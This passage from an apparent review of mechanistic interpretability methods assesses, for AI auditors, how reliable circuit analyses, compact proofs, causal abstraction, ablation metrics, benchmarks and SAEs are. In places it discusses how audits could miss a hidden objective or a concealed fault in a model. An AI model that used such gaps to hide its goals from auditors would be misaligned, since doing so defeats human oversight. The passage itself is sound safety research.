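| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to supply the answer when the name movers stop working |

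The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect only along chosen routes. They then tested what individual heads do. For example, they simulated what a name mover would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads mostly carried the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. When the researchers patched in activations with both signals reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John".

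They put the whole circuit through three tests.

- **Faithfulness.** With everything outside the circuit ablated, apart from the MLPs and other non-attention parts, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. (This is a plain ratio, without subtracting the ablated score as Mueller and colleagues do.) A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well.
- **Completeness.** If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing about equally. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.
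- **Minimality.** Every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads.

The circuit therefore passed random checks of completeness but failed a deliberate search for gaps. Auditors looking for a concealed fault would need the deliberate search, because the fault might lie in a combination that random checks miss.

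Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to stop working when they removed all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed what they did. Some that had contributed little became the main source of the answer, and one negative name mover began to help. Of the eight heads they labelled as backups, four closely resembled name movers and the rest behaved in various other ways. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had taught the model to compensate, but they did not test this. Such compensation means that a developer who removed a harmful circuit might not stop the behaviour, even if the explanation was right about the intact model.

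The explanation led to a successful prediction. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. With the sentence "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that mentioned John again had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model in these cases.

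Judged by the four conditions, the circuit partly succeeds on correctness. The researchers didn't have time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads, and others have since re-tested the circuit more strictly. Coverage is poor. The prompts came from 15 templates, filled in with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects, and adding one sentence was enough to produce a prompt the analysis didn't cover. The account also omits the MLPs, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. On transfer, a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium found heads that didn't fit the pattern, and other researchers have studied a multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla, a much larger model. The task has no bearing on safety.

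The circuit has since become a standard test case, so an AI agent that appears to rediscover it may only be recalling published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

### Models trained to be explained

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model rather than the method of analysis. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. The OpenAI team trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

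The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss on code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

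The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, so it can be described in full. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

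Another circuit tracks whether the code is inside a nested list. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. An auditor would want explanations of this kind, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict an unfamiliar failure and then confirmed it in the complete model.

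When the total number of weights is fixed, removing more connections makes circuits simpler but makes the model worse at predicting code. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. Current chips are built for dense calculations, and the team doesn't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. They say it will be infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

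Their alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In an experiment with a four-layer dense model, they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest building such a bridge for a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception, and using the results in safety cases. This is still a proposal, and an auditor would have to show that the sparse model computed the answer in the same way as the dense one and did not just match its activations.

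The sparse circuits are among the best available on correctness, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they fall short of the strictest standard, causal scrubbing. In that test, researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs, not just its average, and swap activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. Coverage is limited to 20 tasks, and the team interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing simple-looking ones and spending about a day on each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends coverage to single weights, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. The evidence for transfer to deployed systems is mainly the bridges and the shared failure on long lists. On relevance, the forecaster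 Daniel Kokotajlo asked under leogao's forum post about the sparse-circuits paper (2025) how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### From possible to typical

A single good case study refutes the claim that neural networks can't be understood at all. It can also show that a phenomenon exists, which is why the backup heads and the Pizza algorithm are valuable to auditors.

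But these studies can't show how often a behaviour has an explanation that people can find and understand, because the researchers chose cases where they expected to succeed. Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because it has a simple, interpretable solution. Nanda and colleagues note that their task needs only one circuit, whereas larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Gao and colleagues say capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

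To estimate the rate, researchers would have to draw behaviours at random from the model under audit, decide in advance what counts as an explanation, and report failures as well as successes. Even if they explained all 20 behaviours in a sample of 20, the true rate could be as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence. An auditor would also need to know whether harmful behaviours are harder to explain than others.

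## Mathematical results on proof and uniqueness

Even if researchers could explain every behaviour in a random sample, an auditor would still need to know whether an explanation can guarantee anything about the model, and whether a different explanation would fit the evidence just as well. Both questions are partly mathematical, and researchers have made progress on them with very small networks. An explanation can yield a guarantee, but of a kind that helps little with rare harms. The usual tests often fail to single out one explanation.

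### Turning an explanation into a proof

The surest way to establish a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, as Nanda and colleagues could for modular addition. This quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove accuracy with far less computation.

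The study covers 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task called Max-of-K, where K is the length of the list. Each model has a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 48, 20, 3, the 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 48, or 92% of the total, and the model outputs 50.

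To turn this into a proof, the researchers show that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. They then run the calculation on one model's weights, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

A proof that uses no understanding of how the model works has to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. A shorter proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the head further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them could alone. For example, the model is certain to answer 40 on the input 17, 5, 40, 9 if it answers 40 whenever the last number is 9 and the first three positions hold only 40s and copies of one other number from the original input. The proof therefore needs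 to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose these three, with at most three possibilities for how many copies of the other number appear. The proof assumes the worst order each time, so it checks fewer than 270,000 cases instead of 16.8 million.

Reusing shared calculations saved much more computation. The whole proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than checking every input, and it guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average across the models. The saving grows with the length of the list. For lists of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about a billion trillion times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the shorter proof guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

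### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on the four-number task. Five of them show the trade-off.

| Cases the proof checks | What it takes from the explanation | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | The model has separate paths for attending and copying; order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
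| Combinations of two numbers | Attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified matrices | A few dominant patterns stand in for most of the attention calculation | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest error estimates | As above | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last two strategies shorten only parts of the calculation. The researchers found no shorter way to handle the copying step, so the total length barely changes at this size.

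Understanding how a model works helps to prove stronger guarantees about it. In the third strategy, a technique that exploits how little some components vary raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. Within one type of proof, the models that matched the explanation more closely also received better guarantees. But a shorter proof has to leave out more detail, and it must assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most, whereas a faithfulness test might set them to their average.

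This can turn harmless noise into a serious obstacle. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After the researchers removed the main patterns from these matrices, what remained looked like noise. In the model they studied most closely, this residue changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score on the same scale, so the residue does little damage.

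But discovering that requires multiplying the matrices in full, which the shortest proofs avoid. An estimate that takes little computation, based on the size of each matrix, has to allow for the errors reinforcing each other at every multiplication, and it gives a limit of 2,732. The range of scores from 0 to 63 is only about 440, so the proof can't rule out that the head attends to a 0 instead of a 63. Better methods lowered the limit to 97, or to 5.7 with more computation.

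Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem would be much worse in a deep model, even one whose main mechanisms researchers understood well. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, but the result would no longer be a strict guarantee.

They say that whether the approach can scale to larger models is an open question, and that the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself scales. Their stated next step was only to study one-layer transformers with an MLP, trained on modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025, treats compact proofs mainly as a way to score explanations that researchers have found by other means.

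Compact proofs do have one property that auditors should value. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. In a compact proof, gaps in understanding make the guarantee weaker, but they don't make it false. (One technical gap remains, because the proofs treat the model's arithmetic as exact while computers round their results.)

### Average accuracy and rare harm

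The guarantees in the table all have the same form:

average score over inputs drawn from D ≥ b

Here D is a known distribution of inputs, and b is the guaranteed minimum. In the Max-of-K proofs, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and every list of numbers is equally likely.

High average accuracy can hide complete failure on a small group of inputs. In these models, the copying mechanism is reliable only for numbers above about 6. If a model gave the wrong answer to every list that contained only numbers from 0 to 6, it would fail on 7⁴ = 2,401 lists, but its average accuracy could still be 99.986%. Anyone who wanted the model to fail could use one of those lists every time.

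More generally, suppose a model fails on a share ε of the inputs in D, and no input is more than w times as likely in real use as it is in D. The failure rate in use is then at most wε. If ε is 0.01% and w is 10, it is at most 0.1%. But attackers who discover the failing inputs can send only those, so w could be 10,000 or more, which raises the limit to 100%. Even without attackers, a system that handles 10 million requests a day with a failure rate of 0.01% fails 1,000 times a day.

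The Max-of-K proofs establish more than average accuracy. They certify that the model answers correctly on every input in particular groups, which is a worst-case guarantee within those groups. Gross and colleagues can therefore calculate a bound for any other input distribution by reweighting the groups. However, a 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 of the possible lists uncertified. The model gets most of them right, but the accuracy bound for a user who sends only those lists is zero.

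An auditor would also need an exact definition of failure, which is easy to write for a task like finding the largest number but doesn't exist for deception or harmful advice. The proof also requires a known set of inputs, and nobody can specify in advance every input a general assistant will receive from users, documents and search tools. A compact proof might suit a narrow component with a precisely defined task and limited inputs, but a bound on average accuracy can't support a claim that a frontier system never behaves harmfully in open use.

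### Many explanations for one small network

A proof's guarantee holds even if another explanation would have worked equally well, because the calculation uses the model's actual weights. But auditors who rely on the explanation itself, for example to predict what the model will do in unfamiliar situations, need to know whether other explanations fit equally well.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to mechanistic explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including:

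- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two versions always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps sometimes differ. When both inputs are 1, both brackets are true in the first version and false in the second. An explanation should establish which steps the network uses.

The network is small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They ran each one on its own and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. They then found 45,543 ways to label the neurons in these circuits as logic gates consistent with their activations, or about 536 per circuit.

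They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two candidate algorithms and then searching for neurons that might hold their intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of cases in which the outputs agree. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

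These totals probably overstate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But the network also passed the test perfectly for two different algorithms, which are conflicting explanations of how it works.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

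Networks that learned several logic gates at once, however, had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a model that has to use its neurons for many tasks may have fewer competing explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

The findings of Méloux and colleagues depend on what counts as a valid explanation. Their circuits only had to reproduce the right outputs, while Wang and colleagues also tested their GPT-2 circuit for completeness and minimality. The networks Méloux and colleagues studied were tiny and had no attention heads. They accept that language models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does. I would apply the same burden of proof in an audit.

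### Mappings that can fit almost anything

The algorithm-first test is an application of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, so that interventions on one have the same effects as matching interventions on the other. The definition sets no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is almost empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

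- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, a perfect mapping exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. Roughly, the mapping can recover the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and return an activation that produces that output. The match then results from the mapping's calculations and provides no information about how the network solves the task.

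Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for real models. But the theorem shows only that a mapping exists, and finding it might require impossibly detailed knowledge of the network. They therefore tried to train such mappings for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John" that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the two names.

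With flexible mappings, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models with random weights on test examples. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. An auditor who saw only the match score would have concluded that an untrained network was running the algorithm.

One attempt failed in a simpler experiment, where a network compared two pairs of inputs. A candidate algorithm that began by copying the first input stayed near 50% with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a mapping that was too small, so practical limits can sometimes keep the test meaningful even where the theorem guarantees a perfect match.

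### Restricting the mapping or accepting several explanations

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. This worked fairly well in the Pythia experiment. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task.

The restriction is justified only if models store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues are more doubtful, citing growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. They also see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

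A linear mapping seems a sensible default for an auditor who wants to confirm that a particular mechanism exists, but it is much less reassuring for showing that a mechanism is absent. A search limited to linear mappings could miss a hidden objective that the model stores non-linearly, while a search that allows very flexible mappings might appear to find one in a model that has none.

To help filter out false matches, auditors could repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights and disregard any match that is equally good there. They would also need to know what the researchers assumed about the mapping. This is one reason Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers that make causal claims to state such assumptions openly.

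More precise predictions can also rule out rival explanations. Zhong and colleagues could tell Pizza networks from Clock networks because the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two input numbers are only in the Pizza algorithm.

Another reply is to accept several explanations if they are equally useful for predicting and controlling the model. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but give identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider this position legitimate if researchers say what the explanation is for.

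An explanation that isn't unique can serve as audit evidence only if the rival explanations agree on the question the auditor has to answer. For example, a model might have refused 1,000 dangerous requests because it recognises harmful intent or because it reacts to certain words. Both explanations fit all 1,000 cases, but they predict opposite responses to a dangerous request in unusual language. The auditor should write such requests and test the model on them. If no available test can separate the two explanations, the audit conclusion should rely only on what they have in common.

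## Controlled tests of whether an explanation is correct

Auditors can compare rival explanations only if the test results reflect the model rather than the researcher's choice of settings. To check this, researchers have repeated published experiments with small changes and applied their methods to networks whose mechanisms they already knew and to networks that had learned nothing. The published circuits they re-tested were much better than random ones, but the scores depended heavily on how they were measured. Some popular measures of quality barely distinguish a trained model from a random one.

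### Causal scrubbing

An explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a component only detects whether a number is even, its activation for 8 should work just as well when the input is 14. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by making such swaps and checking whether the model still behaves the same way. Redwood used the test to refine its accounts of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another network checks whether brackets balance.

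This test is stricter than measuring faithfulness, because it checks what each component is supposed to do as well as which components belong in the circuit. It also takes a lot of compute. The full test treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. GPT-2 small has about 95 million billion paths. (Each of its 12 layers offers 26 options: a path can skip the attention heads or pass through one of 12, and then skip the MLP or pass through it.) Researchers therefore often test only which components or paths matter, and not what each one does.

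### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into such a test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- what value to put in their place
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

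They then re-tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for choosing between "Mary" and "John". Wang and colleagues had measured its faithfulness at 87% by setting heads outside the circuit to their average activations. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates connections and distinguishes token positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

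The result also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (80% + 200%)/2, or 140%.

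Scores also varied between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

Two reasonable tests of the same circuit can give very different results, as they did for a 2.8-billion-parameter model's circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays. The circuit did much better when researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with averages than when they replaced them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. In the second test, it never gave the right answer, because the replacement activations supplied a wrong one. This didn't refute the original study, which had only tried to find where the model recalls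 the fact.

### The same circuit under two ablations

A small constructed network shows why the results can conflict. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which mechanism the resulting network contains. One Tracr network outputs the share of characters so far that are "x" at each position in a sequence. For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

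An attention head in the second layer does the averaging. It receives information about which characters are "x" through an MLP and information about their positions through a direct connection from the input. Miller and colleagues asked whether the direct connection belongs in the circuit. Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit without this connection and tests it in two ways.

1. **Use the value from another sequence.** In the sequence z, w, w, y, x, the fourth character is still in fourth place, so the replacement contains the same information about positions as the original. At the fourth position, the head still averages 0, 1, 0 and 1 and outputs 0.5. The circuit passes.
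2. **Set the value to zero.** The head loses the information about positions and can't separate earlier characters from later ones. If it averaged over all five, it would output 0.4 everywhere. The circuit fails.

Both results are right because the first test identifies only connections that carry information that differs between inputs, while the second also identifies connections that carry the same necessary information every time. Confusing the two tests can make a good method look bad. In an earlier study, three algorithms for finding circuits failed to recover all of this circuit because the answer key was based on setting activations to zero, while the algorithms replaced them with values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues corrected the key and adapted two of the algorithms to ablate connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

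The choice of ablation method could matter a great deal in an audit. If every prompt begins with the same instructions from the developer, a mechanism that responds only to those instructions stays active when researchers ablate with averages or with values from other prompts. A circuit could therefore omit that mechanism without losing any faithfulness.

### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore turns three claims about an ideal circuit into statistical tests.

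- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** After the researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

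They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four circuits that other researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences in a two-layer model. The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, supplies the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The percentages below show how often each circuit did better than the full model.

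| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| "Mary" and "John" | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the main results list the circuit as minimal, but in the appendix, fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from random ones.

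The two circuits in GPT-2 small, the only ordinary language model in the group, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the greater-than circuit, and about 20% from the "Mary" and "John" circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. But both circuits were significantly more faithful than random ones containing 90% of the model's connections. This result would be very unlikely if the original researchers had picked components at random.

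Removal was a poor test on its own. Replacing activations throughout the whole model with values from altered prompts caused less damage than replacing them only in one of these two circuits. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros.

A circuit passes each of the three strict tests if the test finds no significant fault. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests. With only 40 prompts, for example, a circuit that beat the model on just 12 of them would pass the equivalence test.

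### Networks with known circuits

Tracr networks follow programs that people wrote, so they may be easier to explain than networks that learned from data. In InterpBench, researchers instead train a network to implement a circuit they have chosen. Mueller and colleagues used this approach for one of the five models in their benchmark, MIB, with the "Mary" and "John" task. The other four are ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

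On the ordinary models, the benchmark can measure only how closely circuits of various sizes match the full model's behaviour. On the constructed model, it can also measure whether a method finds the right connections. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. These are some of the results for the "Mary" and "John" task:

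| Method | Known circuit: correct ranking (1 is best) | GPT-2 small: distance from model's behaviour (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: distance from model's behaviour (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
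| Comparing vectors without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The gradient methods estimate the effect of patching, because patching every connection takes too long in a large model. The gradient method that varies inputs did best on average across the benchmark. On GPT-2 small, its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, but on the constructed model it ranked a wrong connection above a right one 29% of the time.

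Patching each connection in turn gave the best result on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they had to use fewer examples for this slow method, or because testing connections one at a time doesn't predict what happens when many are missing. Comparing vectors without intervening ranked the known connections as well as the best overall method did, but its circuits matched the ordinary models poorly. One constructed model is weak evidence, but it suggests that a close match in behaviour doesn't guarantee the right connections.

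The circuit a method finds can also depend on which prompts the researchers sampled. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to improve on the benchmark's results. Two of the most effective techniques were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable, which suggests that instability had been a source of error. Auditors could check for instability by repeating the search on fresh samples of prompts and placing more trust in the connections that reappear most often.

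### Finding a variable inside a model

The benchmark's second part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, such as the 1 that people carry when they add 17 and 25. To check a proposed location, Mueller and colleagues run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the value at that location with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the location is right and the model adds this way, it should answer 32 instead of 42.

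Distributed alignment search, which uses labeled examples of the variable to look for directions with the expected effect, performed best in the original benchmark. SAE features did no better than neurons (the individual numbers in the activation). The researchers used labeled examples to select both the features and the neurons to change, so a lack of labels alone doesn't explain the SAEs' poor performance.

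This test only partly meets an auditor's needs. Investigators must specify a variable in advance, but they may not know what form a hidden objective would take. The test also discards every example the model gets wrong, and those may be the ones an auditor most wants to understand.

In the later competition, methods that used non-linear functions improved results substantially. It isn't clear how much of that improvement reflects a better understanding of the models, since the flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained also fit networks with random weights.

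### Results from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and, for comparison, on copies of the same models with random weights.

They scored the features with a common automated method. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to judge whether marked words in passages activate the feature. A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active.

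In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, and the SAEs reconstructed both kinds of activation about equally well. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the method needs some structure, but that structure can come from the text. If a random network gives the word "Paris" a consistent activation, an SAE can find a feature for "Paris" and a language model can describe it accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about the city.

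Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, while most features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have found something of value in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing of value there. Earlier work on chess had also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

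A developer might show auditors a list of a million features with accurate descriptions as evidence that it understands its model. Auditors should ask how the same procedure scores on a randomised copy of the model, because an accurate description shows when a feature is active, but not that the model learned the feature in training.

### A direction the network does not use

Patching can also create an effect that has nothing to do with how the network normally works when researchers patch one direction in an activation instead of the whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem and gives examples from language models, including on the "Mary" and "John" task.

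Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and is (1, 0) for inputs of type A and (−1, 0) for inputs of type B. No later component reads the first number. Changing the second would strongly affect the output, but it is 0 on every normal input. The network therefore uses neither number to tell the two types apart.

A researcher now patches only the direction halfway between the two numbers' axes, copying its value from an A input into a B input. The B activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes because the second number is no longer 0. The patch has used the unread first number to switch on the dormant second one, but the result makes it look as if the researcher has found the direction in which the network stores the difference between A and B.

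In this example, patching the whole activation would expose the mistake, because changing (−1, 0) to (1, 0) would leave the output the same. Distributed alignment search, the best method in the original benchmark, is particularly prone to this problem because it searches for directions whose patching changes the output as predicted. It can find an illusory direction as easily as a real one. An auditor who accepted an illusory direction might monitor something that has no role in the model's ordinary behaviour.

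### SAEs against simpler methods

Even a real feature may be less useful than a simpler tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes trained on SAE features against probes and other classifiers trained on the original activations. They used 113 datasets and included conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce or mislabelled examples. The SAE probes performed better on some datasets, but adding them to the set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

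Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that probes on the original activations generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of prompts than probes on SAE features. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

Supporters of SAEs reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that SAEs are most useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. Auditors can't train a probe to detect a fault that nobody has thought of, because they have no labelled examples of it.

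The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that SAEs find such faults reliably. The evidence favours starting with a probe when the concern is known and there are good examples of it. The relevant test for unknown concerns is whether investigators who use SAEs find more hidden faults than those who don't.

### Errors that need a known answer

With access to the weights, auditors could run many of these checks on a frontier model. They could vary the ablation, examine the worst prompts, remove connections that should be necessary if the explanation is correct, and compare the results with those from a randomised copy of the model and a simple probe. This would catch explanations that depend on one choice of settings, contain unnecessary parts, or look just as good for a network that has learned nothing.

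Auditors can measure how often their method misses a mechanism only on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Error rates from small constructed networks are a weak guide to error rates on a frontier model, since a method can look much better even on one ordinary language model than on another. On the same task, patching each connection in turn produced nearly perfect matches on GPT-2 small and poor ones on Qwen-2.5.

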